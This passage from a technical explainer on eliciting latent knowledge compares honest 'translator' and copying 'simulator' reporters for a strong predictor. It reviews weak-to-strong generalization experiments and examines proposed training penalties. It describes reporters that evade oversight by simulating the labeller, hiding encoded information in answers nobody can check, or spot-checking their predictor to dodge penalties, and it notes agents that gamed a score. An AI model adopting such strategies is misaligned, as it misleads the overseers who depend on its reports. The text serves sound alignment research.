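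For this to help, the training set must contain problems that the predictor has solved and that take a lot of computation to solve again in the human's terms. Easy problems give the translator no advantage. Impossible problems, such as reading an encrypted message, don't help either, because neither the predictor nor the simulator can solve them. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone might design a suitable dataset. Even if the fastest reporter weren't fully honest but contained a translator, they thought this would solve the hardest part of the problem, because researchers could then try to extract the translator.

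The argument also requires labels that are better than the weak model's own. If the weak model supplies the labels, a plain simulator can reproduce them with one run of a small network per predicted video, and difficult footage doesn't slow it down. In EleutherAI's experiments, for example, running the smaller model took roughly a sixteenth of the work of running the larger one. A speed penalty would favour a translator that reads a few activations over a simulator that runs the whole weak model. It would not necessarily favour it over a reporter that had found a quick approximation to the weak model's answers. (ARC has considered many other penalties, including one in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* that rewards reporters whose answers vary more.)

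### What changes when the labeller is a network

A small weak model can take very few bits to specify. The one in the vault example has three trajectories. Two of their probabilities determine P, since the third follows from them, and storing two at 16 bits each takes 32 bits. Three more bits record which trajectories show a diamond on camera, so the simulator needs about 35 bits, apart from the inference procedure. The translator has to recognise a faked feed in the strong predictor's internal state, however the predictor represents one, and it would be surprising if 35 bits were enough for that.

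With language models, translation can instead take fewer bits to specify than simulation. A weak model with half a billion parameters takes 8 billion bits to write out in full at 16 bits per parameter. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, takes about 65,000 bits for a layer with 4,096 activations. If such a probe can read the strong predictor's knowledge of a fact, an exact copy of the weak model takes more than 100,000 times as many bits as translation.

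However, the simulator may need far less than an exact copy of the weak model. If a small model judges the sentiment of a review mostly by counting positive words, a reporter needs that count to predict its answers, not all half a billion parameters. The strong predictor may already compute something close to the count for other purposes. The 8 billion bits are therefore an upper limit, and the number actually needed depends on how complicated the weak model's behaviour is on the training questions.

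This reuse of the predictor's machinery is called *weight sharing*, and it was the second reason in Christiano's original argument. When people provide the labels, weight sharing makes simulation much easier to learn, because a strong predictor needs a good model of human behaviour anyway. Christiano and colleagues thought that a reporter trained together with its predictor would almost inevitably draw on that model. They still concentrated on reporters that learn to model people by themselves, because preventing weight sharing wouldn't stop a reporter from doing this.

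They also considered whether weight sharing could favour the translator. If the predictor must contain a detailed model of people, its description is long, and a translator that specifies how human concepts fit into the predictor might shorten that description. They were sceptical, because a simulator also fully describes how people answer questions and would shorten that part of the predictor just as much.

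The head start is much smaller when the weak model is a particular small network, because the predictor may have to learn that network's errors from scratch, as Burns and colleagues warned. Simulation would then have an advantage only if the errors were simple or the strong predictor already computed the features that produce them.

Some systems might not need to learn how to simulate the weak model. An AI agent that can run code and has the weak model's weights on disk can call the weak model as a subroutine. It needs only a few instructions to pass the predicted footage to the weak model and return its answer. A strong predictor that developers made by enlarging the weak model could also reuse the original computation, if it survived the extra training. An ordinary reporter that only reads activations cannot call the weak model, so experiments with probes may find less simulation than would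 occur in a system with tools.

### The case that translation is simpler

Many researchers expect training to favour honest answers. After seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano reported in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that a large fraction of those optimistic about alignment expected to find some way to get smart enough models to report their beliefs. The intuition is that the predictor already has to understand the situation, and saying what it understands is more natural to learn than working out what someone else would say.

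The intuition is strongest for two language models. Both learn from human writing, which is full of human categories, so the stronger one is likely to represent "diamond" and "stolen" in some accessible form. It is less clear that this would remain true as predictors keep getting stronger. A predictor with unlimited computing power would predict best by tracking every molecule, and would then not need a separate representation of a diamond. Nobody knows whether predictors become dangerous before or after they start to rely less on human categories.

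In Christiano's comparison, c could also be short. The simulator's map c* adds little to the program's length, partly because the program already contains P, O and O′, which c* uses. He thought c might be considerably simpler than c* if a program had to specify its map before any of those.

The reporter could also leave part of its translation for training to fill in. Christiano and colleagues imagined a predictor that reasons about quarks. The reporter would store a few facts about diamond, such as that it is rare, hard and sparkly and comes from the Earth's mantle, instead of the exact configurations of quarks that count as diamond. Training would then search for a function of the quarks that fits those facts. A few facts may be enough to identify diamond, whereas the simulator needs everything the labeller believes about it. But a function describing what people *think* is diamond would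 fit the facts too, so the reporter also needs a short way to exclude that function, and Christiano and colleagues weren't sure that one exists.

Another possibility is that the translator's parameters also help describe the predictor. Someone who already knows the weak model would learn a good deal about the strong predictor by learning how the weak model's concepts fit into it. The predictor and translator together might therefore take fewer bits to describe than the predictor and simulator. This can't help much if the predictor's description is already short. The laws of the Game of Life fit into three sentences, so there are few bits to save, even though the grid may contain trillions of cells and the translator may need to store enormous patterns.

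Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected that if the translator could be arbitrarily complex, no practical training method could find it and ARC's problem would be intractable. An ARC author replied that the translator's computation could grow without limit but probably not relative to the predictor's. It might always be 0.1% of the predictor's, for example, so that training both would never be much harder than training the predictor alone. The reply relied on ARC's informal account of knowledge, in which a predictor knows a fact only if it uses the fact to lower its loss. Some part of the predictor must then depend on the fact. The translator's complexity should need to be at most that part's complexity plus an amount that depends only on the human's model.

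This is more hopeful than the 2021 report, which described the worst cases as those where finding a human concept in the predictor is more complex than the predictor itself. But a translator can need much less computation than the predictor and still need more than the simulator. In the Game of Life, checking a million cells for a pattern takes less work than predicting what those cells will do, but the simulator may be faster than either. If the translator always took 0.1% of the predictor's computation, and computation grew in proportion to a network's size, then running a weak model with half a billion parameters would take less computation than translating once the predictor had more than 500 billion parameters.

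## Do strong models copy weak supervisors in experiments?

A strong model trained on a weak model's labels usually copies some of the weak model's errors and corrects others. How many it copies depends largely on how easy the errors are to predict.

Burns and colleagues set the pattern for this research in December 2023, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a large model, the *student*, on labels from a small model, the *supervisor*. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model, the *ceiling* model, on true labels to estimate the best that the student could do.

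Their main measure, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), is how far the student gets from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling's:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, and one that matched the ceiling model would have a PGR of 1.

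On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size. Results were worst for predicting which of several ChatGPT answers a person would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less on chess.

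Almost every student beat its supervisor, which a student that only simulated it could not have done. But the PGR is an average over all test questions, so a student can have a fairly high PGR while copying many of its supervisor's errors.

### Counting the copied errors

A more direct measure is agreement, the share of test questions on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the two models must share some errors, because they can agree on a right answer only when the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues often found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy after plain fine-tuning, on all three kinds of task.

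When a question has only two possible answers, the supervisor's accuracy, the student's accuracy and their rate of agreement determine exactly how many errors they share. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, the student is right on 75%, and they agree on 80%. Both are then wrong on (0.80 + 1 − 0.70 − 0.75) / 2 = 17.5% of questions, or 58% of the supervisor's errors. If their errors were unrelated, the student would share 25% of the supervisor's errors.

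Training curves also showed copying. On the preference task, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the data. The students had not yet seen any example twice, so they were learning a general pattern in the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual labels. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the true labels. Burns and colleagues expected that with unlimited data, a student fitted to weak labels would copy its supervisor perfectly. The description-length argument for simulation also implies that the advantage of copying grows with the amount of data.

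Larger students, however, agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit those errors and training rewarded them for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of other, smaller pretrained models, at least when data is limited.

They also reduced copying by adding an *auxiliary confidence loss* to the training objective. This term strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed more with the true answers than with the labels it was trained on. But the method reinforces whatever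 the student already predicts, so it helps only where those predictions are better than the labels. When the student was small, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

A student can make the same error as its supervisor without copying it, because some questions are hard for both models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* separates the two cases by comparing the student with the ceiling model, in experiments that also used a confidence loss. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so the student repeated the supervisor's error the other 28.1% of the time. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time.

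If the ceiling model's answers represent the strong model's knowledge, all of these questions are disagreement inputs. A weak-model simulator would agree with the supervisor on all of them, and a direct translator would agree on none. The students agreed with the supervisor 28% of the time when it was wrong and 42% of the time when it was right, which puts them between the two but closer to translation. Some of this agreement would occur without any copying, because two training runs of the same model rarely give the same answer to every question.

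### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues then made the supervisor's errors easy or hard to predict. In one experiment, they trained linear probes on a medium-sized model's internal representation of some science questions. The supervisor probe used only some of the representation's features and the student probe used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The student barely improved on its supervisor.

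They then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than these labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. In a third version, they took the labels of a supervisor with 300 features and added random flips. This student learned to ignore the flips but still copied the supervisor's own errors, so its accuracy ended up close to that of the supervisor's original labels.

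Full-sized language models behaved similarly. When Burns and colleagues put all the label errors on the longest prompts, so that the errors followed a simple pattern, students learned them much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

The most extreme test put the supervisor's label in the prompt itself, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then simulate the supervisor by copying one word. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. An AI agent that can run the weak model as a subroutine would have similarly easy access to the weak model's labels.

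This is why Burns and colleagues warned that future models will probably imitate people more easily than these students imitated small language models, so the paper's main results may be too optimistic. The results with the label in the prompt show how large the difference could be.

### Which errors a student inherits

A student can also beat its supervisor without drawing on any knowledge of the right answer. Suppose that the answers are numbers, that squared error measures accuracy, and that the supervisor's labels equal the truth plus an error e. The student can represent only some functions, and training finds the one closest to the labels. It therefore inherits the part of e that it can represent and filters out the rest. For a simple linear student of this kind, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give its improvement over the supervisor as

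gain = ‖Qe‖² − A

Here ‖Qe‖² is the mean square of the part of the error that the student can't represent, and A is the error the student would have even with true labels. If the student can represent the truth, A is zero and the gain equals the student's *misfit*, the mean squared difference between its answers and the labels. Li and Cai credit this result to Charikar and colleagues (2024).

In this account, a student improves on its supervisor by failing to fit the labels. A student that could represent every function would reproduce the supervisor's errors and gain nothing. Pretraining affects what a model can easily represent, so which labels it fails to fit may still reflect something it has learned. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that misfit theories often assume the student can represent the truth without explaining why a larger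 student is usually needed.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other limits that theories rely on, including heavier regularisation and stopping training before the student has fully absorbed the supervisor's errors. It also cites distillation experiments in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain, even between language models with a large gap in capacity. A reporter trained on a weak model's answers to millions of questions could lose the gain in the same way.

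Li and Cai also show that it is impossible to tell from the outputs alone whether a student will improve on its supervisor. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor labels every example 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. If the true label is ½u + v, the student has dropped the one term the supervisor had exactly right, and its mean squared error is 4.25 against the supervisor's 3.25. If the true label is −½u − v, dropping v helps, and the student's error is 8.25 against 11.25. The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers are identical in both cases, so an investigator needs either some true labels or additional knowledge of how the supervisor learned.

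Students can do worse than their supervisors in practice too, especially when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. Copying alone can't explain this, since a perfect copy would have been as accurate as the supervisor. The students may have lost correct parts of the labels, as in the coin example.

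The proposed remedy, RAVEN, trains the student on labels from several weak models at once. The student starts with examples on which the weak models all agree, then learns how much weight to give each model. In most cases, it gave the most weight to the most accurate weak model without any true labels.

Misleading cues cause similar trouble. For example, a weak model might tell cows from camels by whether the background is pasture or desert. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses this mathematically for a regression task. Given enough labels, the student beats the supervisor if unusual cases, such as a cow in a desert, are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels. Otherwise, the student can fail to improve on the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink with the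 square of the difference in how common those cases are. The vault could have this mismatch, since a weak model might learn from nights with almost no tampering and then label plans from a search that favours tampering.

### Models that already make the same mistakes

Language models share many errors even before one learns from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

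Later studies found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

These findings and the evidence that larger students copy less could both be true. Error overlap is greatest when both models are accurate, but Burns and colleagues kept the supervisors small as they made the students larger.

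Copying is harder to study when the student and supervisor already make the same errors, because their agreement then overstates copying and there are fewer inputs on which they disagree to test. Shared errors also limit what the student can gain. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the student improved less when the two models' mistakes were more alike before training (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). Using more supervisors may not help either. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

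### Newer models and better methods

Plain fine-tuning still leaves most of the gap on some tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base in predicting which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours.

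One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, predicts the supervisor's mistakes to help remove them from the training labels. It measures which answer the strong model prefers before any fine-tuning, then estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, based on factors such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the two models agree. It combines the strong model's preference with this error estimate by Bayes' rule, and the student trains on the corrected labels.

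The results transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives PGRs of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding for the agents' best method, while their second-best method reduced performance on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correction method on the larger Claude Sonnet 4, the score improved by only half a point, which is within the noise. They suspected they hadn't elicited the larger model's preferences well enough.

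A high PGR also doesn't guarantee that the student used its own knowledge. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the supervisor. Wen and colleagues disqualified such entries. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and be scored against the true answers, which nobody would have for the questions that matter in the vault.

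Another approach is to discard labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that learns which of the weak model's labels to trust and trains the student only on those. Students performed almost as well as models trained on true labels in question answering, mathematics and chess, where plain fine-tuning had struggled.

### Looking for the true answer inside the model

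A student that copies its supervisor's errors may still represent the right answer internally. Burns and colleagues found some evidence of this on a subset of the language tasks. Linear probes trained with true labels reached an average accuracy of 72% on the original strong model. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels, some of them wrong, made the right answers easier for these probes to recover and raised their accuracy to 78%. This was close to the 82% accuracy of a model fine-tuned on true labels.

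Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this idea with models they fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a wrong rule when the name was Bob. For addition, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. When Bob was asked whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, the answer depended on whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never". The researchers made 96 of these models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

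They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. Such a probe could learn to detect either the true answer or the answer the model was about to give, because for Alice these were nearly always the same. The same ambiguity exists between a translator and a simulator, and prompts with Bob resolve it.

Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while some probes on later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. On hard questions with Bob in the prompt, the best method averaged 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers from Alice's prompts. The best method therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two probes.

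The result depended on the layer probed and the wording of the prompts. The researchers chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the training questions, since later layers were less reliable. Varying the prompt wording reduced the average recovery on one model from 63% to 41%. Two datasets, on capital cities and authors, were of little use for comparing probes, because probes trained on Bob's wrong answers did about as well there as probes trained on the truth.

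Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without working out the correct answers. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question whose pattern of outputs was unusual by comparison. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. A similar detector might be useful for a reporter even if nobody can extract a translation from the reporter.

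Quirky models are probably easier to read than a real strong predictor. Their training includes correct answers to the same questions the probes are meant to answer, so it favors computing those answers in a form close to the model's output. The vault's predictor is trained only to forecast footage, and may never represent "the diamond is gone" in a form that is so easy to read.

### What shared concepts make easy

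In nearly all these experiments, the two models already share the concepts in the question. Both learned from human writing what a positive review or a capital city is. The student can therefore answer correctly using its own version of the concept, without a complicated map c. Its success shows that it didn't just copy the supervisor, but gives little evidence about whether training could find a translation between very different ontologies.

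A high PGR also doesn't show whether the student is a translator or a best-effort simulator. Suppose a weak model judges reviews by counting positive words and misses sarcasm. A student that correctly catches the sarcasm might be reporting what it knows, or it might be reasoning more carefully from the same text with the same concepts. In the vault example, these questions correspond to a camera trick that the weak model could represent but overlooked, rather than to the memory trick, which a best-effort simulator would miss.

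The closest thing to an exception is an experiment in which Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise linear probes on DINO, a vision model pretrained without category labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of test images. A probe trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and one trained on true labels reached 74.9%, giving a PGR of 41.5%. AlexNet's labels were therefore enough to find a partial translation from DINO's features into AlexNet's categories. But the probe trained on true labels shows that a weighted sum of DINO's features already identifies most of those categories. In the Game of Life example, by contrast, the translator may have to detect a million-cell pattern to recognise a single object.

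## Testing a reporter against the weak model's own answers

An investigator who can run both the weak model and the reporter can compare their answers on any input. If the reporter is only a copy of the weak model, the answers will always match.

### Running the comparison

For the vault, the test would go like this:

1. Choose a plan that the reporter never saw in training.
2. Run the strong predictor on the plan, and keep both its forecast footage and its internal state.
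3. Give the plan and the footage to the weak model, and record its answer to the question.
4. Give the internal state to the reporter, and record its answer to the same question.
5. Take the inputs where the weak model is wrong and the strong predictor has the information to do better. Count how often the reporter sides with the weak model and how often with the truth.

The first four steps need no true labels. They can show that a reporter isn't a copy of the weak model, since one clear difference between their answers is enough. Showing that it *is* a copy is harder, because a translator also agrees with the weak model whenever the weak model is right. If a translator and the weak model disagree on 1 in 1,000 plans, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no disagreements, so a translator could match the weak model on the whole sample. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about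 3,000 plans.

The fifth step avoids this problem by testing only where the answers should differ. Mallen and colleagues did this with their quirky models, which gave correct answers for Alice and wrong ones for Bob. In one experiment they scored probes only on examples where Alice and Bob disagree, so a score of 1 meant complete alignment with Alice's correct answers and 0 with Bob's. They also compared these probes with ten million randomly weighted ones, because some random probes do well by luck. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts.

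A similar test of a reporter needs controls, since two networks trained on the same labels rarely agree on everything. One control could be a reporter trained to imitate the weak model on every kind of input, and another could be one trained on true answers. The tested reporter's rate of agreement with the weak model should fall between those of the two controls.

### Finding inputs where the answers should differ

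If the reporter is a copy of the weak model, the two never differ, so searching for plans on which they differ won't find the right test cases. The search has to use some other sign that the strong predictor knows more than the weak model.

One sign is a difference between the two networks' forecasts. On the memory trick, the weak model gives a 91% chance of a diamond on camera, and the strong predictor gives 100%. An investigator could search for plans with large gaps like this without knowing where the diamond is. But an excellent new lock would produce the same gap if the weak model didn't understand locks, even though the diamond really would be safe.

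On some inputs where the translator and the simulator disagree, the strong predictor and the weak model still make the same camera forecast. Suppose the strong predictor assigns 90% to a theft hidden by a faked camera feed, 9% to a theft in plain view and 1% to a safe diamond. It and the weak model both give a 91% chance that the camera will show a diamond. But the translator reports a 99% chance of theft, while the simulator reports 10%.

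To test a reporter against the weak model's answers, someone has to find out what actually happened. Mallen and colleagues discuss *sandwiching*, in which researchers choose a task that experts can do, try to elicit the answers with only non-experts' help, and then have the experts check the results. In a simulated vault, the experimenter knows where the diamond is and can keep the memory trick out of the weak model's training data. The Alignment Research Center considered training reporters in simulations for this reason, but worried that a reporter might translate in a simulation but not in the real world. A reporter that passes a simulated test might likewise fail to translate in the real world.

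The experimenter also has to check that the strong predictor understands the trick. One way is to change the plan slightly so that the trick fails and the camera shows the theft. If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage for both versions in many such pairs, it is probably tracking whether the trick works.

Methods that look for truth inside a model without reliable labels are a poor substitute for knowing the answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on data where another feature was more prominent to the model than truth. On political statements, most methods did well when the prompt asked about political leaning and badly when it asked about factual correctness. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that could be more prominent than truth,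 and the weak model's beliefs could be another. The methods also struggled when nearly all the training examples had the same label, as they would for a vault where theft is rare. Combining several predictors helped only partly.

### When disagreement is a good sign

Under some conditions, a student's misfit (its remaining disagreement with the weak labels) guarantees an improvement at least as large, which seems to remove the need for true labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proved this for squared error, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to classification:

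student's loss ≤ weak model's loss − D(student, weak model)

Both losses are measured against the truth, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the weak model's loss is 0.60 nats and the divergence is 0.15 nats, the student's loss is at most 0.45 nats.

The guarantee holds only if the student can represent the truth, can represent any weighted average of two functions it can represent, and minimises D with its own probabilities in the first position, the reverse of ordinary training. Neural networks generally fail the second condition, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju averaged up to about 100 classifiers on top of the strong model's representation, which leaves an error that shrinks as the number of classifiers grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* drops the first two conditions but adds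 an error term that has to be small.

The result is less useful for a reporter than it looks, because it guarantees an improvement only where the reporter can't copy the weak model, and a powerful reporter can usually copy it.

### Disagreeing without translating

Rewarding a reporter simply for disagreeing with the weak model would be a mistake. On yes-or-no questions, a reporter can disagree every time by simulating the weak model and reversing its answers, without using any other knowledge. That reporter would fail on the training labels, but one that copied the weak model's answers on familiar inputs and reversed them only on unfamiliar ones would not.

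Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's prize contest proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the plain simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. In its reply, the center described a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that the human would consider possible. In the vault, this reporter's answers would vary for reasons unrelated to the diamond, since it would say "faked feed" on about 11 of every 1,000 inputs that show a diamond, whether or not anyone had tampered with the camera.

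Other entrants wanted the answers to be useful as well as varied. They would train a second AI to do some task using the reporter's answers, such as guessing the predictor's activations, and reward the reporter when the second AI did well. Random answers would get little reward, but a reporter could get a lot by encoding information in its choice of wording. If it had to answer yes or no, it could encode the information in its answers to questions that the labeller can't check, such as those about what is happening on the dark side of the moon (ARC's example). Requiring the answers to be consistent with one another makes such codes harder to compute, though perhaps not impossible.

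A reporter's disagreement with what a human would say is more informative when nobody has trained the reporter to disagree. If they had to deploy a powerful system at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. An alarming answer that a human would not give may reflect knowledge the human lacks. The team warned that this reasoning fails once training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for differing from each other. It also fails if every reporter is a simulator.

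### The simulator that reasons better

The comparison is less likely to detect the best-effort simulator, because it corrects some of the weak model's mistakes. It answers correctly about the camera tricks that the weak model overlooks, as a translator would, and fails only on something like the memory trick.

A test set has to include tricks from outside the weak model's ontology to catch a reporter that simulates the weak model. An experimenter who designed the simulated vault can supply some. But a reporter that passes may still miss effects the experimenter didn't think of, and those are the ones that matter when the strong predictor knows more than anyone else.

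Better labels can shift this boundary but don't eliminate it. Christiano and colleagues imagined AI assistants that help people do science, so that the labeller's ontology keeps growing. The reporter could respond by doing its best inference in the larger ontology. They also saw no guarantee that science would keep up with the predictor, because learning something by gradient descent may take much less computation than learning to explain it.

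They then imagined searching for whatever change to the human's model gives the best predictions. This could produce an excellent model that no longer contains "diamond" or "robber", so nobody could use it to label a theft. Similarly, if an experimenter kept training the weak model until it predicted as well as the strong one, it might catch every trick but lose the variable that people's question was about.

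Another proposal from the contest was to train a model on labels from a series of increasingly careful overseers, tag each label with its overseer's number, and then ask for the answer of an overseer numbered far beyond the end of the series. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might learn to simulate a somewhat better overseer who still misses some tampering. It might also learn how the labels were produced, and then behave badly when given a number that never occurred in training.

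In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this idea. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right, using rewards that often favoured agreeing with the user. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs showed no such improvement.

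This was a short step beyond the training data. The reward for accepting a wrong answer ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the reward for rejecting it was 1, so honesty already earned more reward with the less suggestible evaluators. The evaluator's ontology also had no gaps that mattered, since it included the concept of a sum. A series of weak models would allow a harder test. One could train the reporter on labels from the smaller models, ask it for an ideal labeller's answers, and compare its answers with those of a larger model held out of training. If the reporter's answers shared the larger model's mistakes, it would probably be simulating the next model in the series.

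### Penalising variables computed late

A best-effort simulator and a translator can give the same answers throughout training, so Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how they compute those answers. One difference is that the simulator needs to read the forecast footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator needs to read the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier.

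Suppose the predictor predicts the night's events one minute at a time, the theft happens at minute 20, and the footage ends at minute 60. A translator can report the theft once the predictor has reached minute 20. A simulator has to wait until minute 60, because the thief's fake screen might tear at minute 50 and reveal the theft.

The proposed penalty covers all the computation needed to produce the activations the reporter reads, as well as the reporter's own computation. If it left out the reporter's own computation, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the work itself without penalty.

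The quirky models give the idea some support, since probes on their middle layers followed the truth more reliably than probes on later layers. But their training did not reward computing Bob's answer early.

With such a reward, a reporter can learn to predict the weak model's belief before the footage is complete. Christiano and colleagues imagined a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. If the robber tampers with the camera at minute 5, the predictor can't yet predict whether there will be a theft, but it can already predict that the labeller will see a diamond and believe it is safe. A reporter can stop there and answer "safe", 15 minutes before a translator could determine whether it is.

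This reporter follows the rule "stop when the diamond is certain to be safe, or when the labeller is certain to think so". Training can favour the rule if it ever saves time without reducing accuracy, for example on a night when a fault freezes the picture and nobody steals anything. The shortcut saves even more computation when the weak model is small, because one run on the frozen picture gives the weak model's answer, while following the strong predictor for another 15 minutes might take far more computation. An investigator with full access could see that the reporter stops reading early, but stopping early was supposed to be the sign of a translator.

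Contest entrants suggested other ways to limit what the reporter reads, and the Alignment Research Center found similar problems with them:

- *Fixed activations.* The reporter may read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question. This fails if the predictor stores facts in no fixed place, as it would if it kept a running list of sentences about the world.
- *Random activations.* Many reporters each get a random subset, in the hope that some subsets are enough for translation but not for simulation. If simulation needs far fewer activations, there may be almost no such subsets.
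- *Compressed activations.* Another network compresses the predictor's state until nobody can reconstruct the footage from it. The compressor can do the simulation itself and pass on only what the labeller would believe.

### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

A translator also depends on the details of one predictor. To tell whether a diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. In another predictor those variables would mean something else, and the translator's answers would be nonsense. The simulator needs only the actions and the footage, so it works with any predictor that presents them in the same way.

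A simple test is to train a second strong predictor from a different random start, with its footage in the same format as the first's, and connect the old reporter to it. If the reporter still gives sensible answers, it is probably reading the footage.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to build the idea into training, by penalising a reporter according to how many predictors it works with. Nobody can count them all, so their algorithm searches for a simpler predictor that the reporter still works with. Roughly, the penalty is

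(complexity of the real predictor − complexity of the simplest one that works) + complexity of the reporter

The term in brackets is zero for a reporter that works only with the real predictor, but large for a plain simulator, because the search can find a very simple replacement for the predictor.

A simulator can avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to. It stores a description of the real predictor and makes a random spot check before each answer. If the check fails, it outputs nonsense; otherwise it simulates the labeller as before. In the Game of Life, it could pick a cell and confirm that the cell's next state follows from its neighbours by the usual rules. This reporter works with only one predictor, and the checks take very little computation.

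Let K be the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, S the number for the plain simulator and T the number for the translator. The plain simulator's penalty is about K + S, because it would work with almost any predictor. The checking simulator's penalty is also about K + S, because it has to store the predictor. The translator's penalty is at least T, so it can be lower than theirs only if T is less than K + S. In the Game of Life with million-cell spaceships, T is far larger than K + S, so the simulator's penalty is much lower.

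Large neural networks take billions of bits to write out, which leaves room for a longer translator. But a translator that answers one question may depend on only a small part of the predictor. The search could then simplify the rest, and the translator would have to compensate for the difference.

### Hiding the simulator

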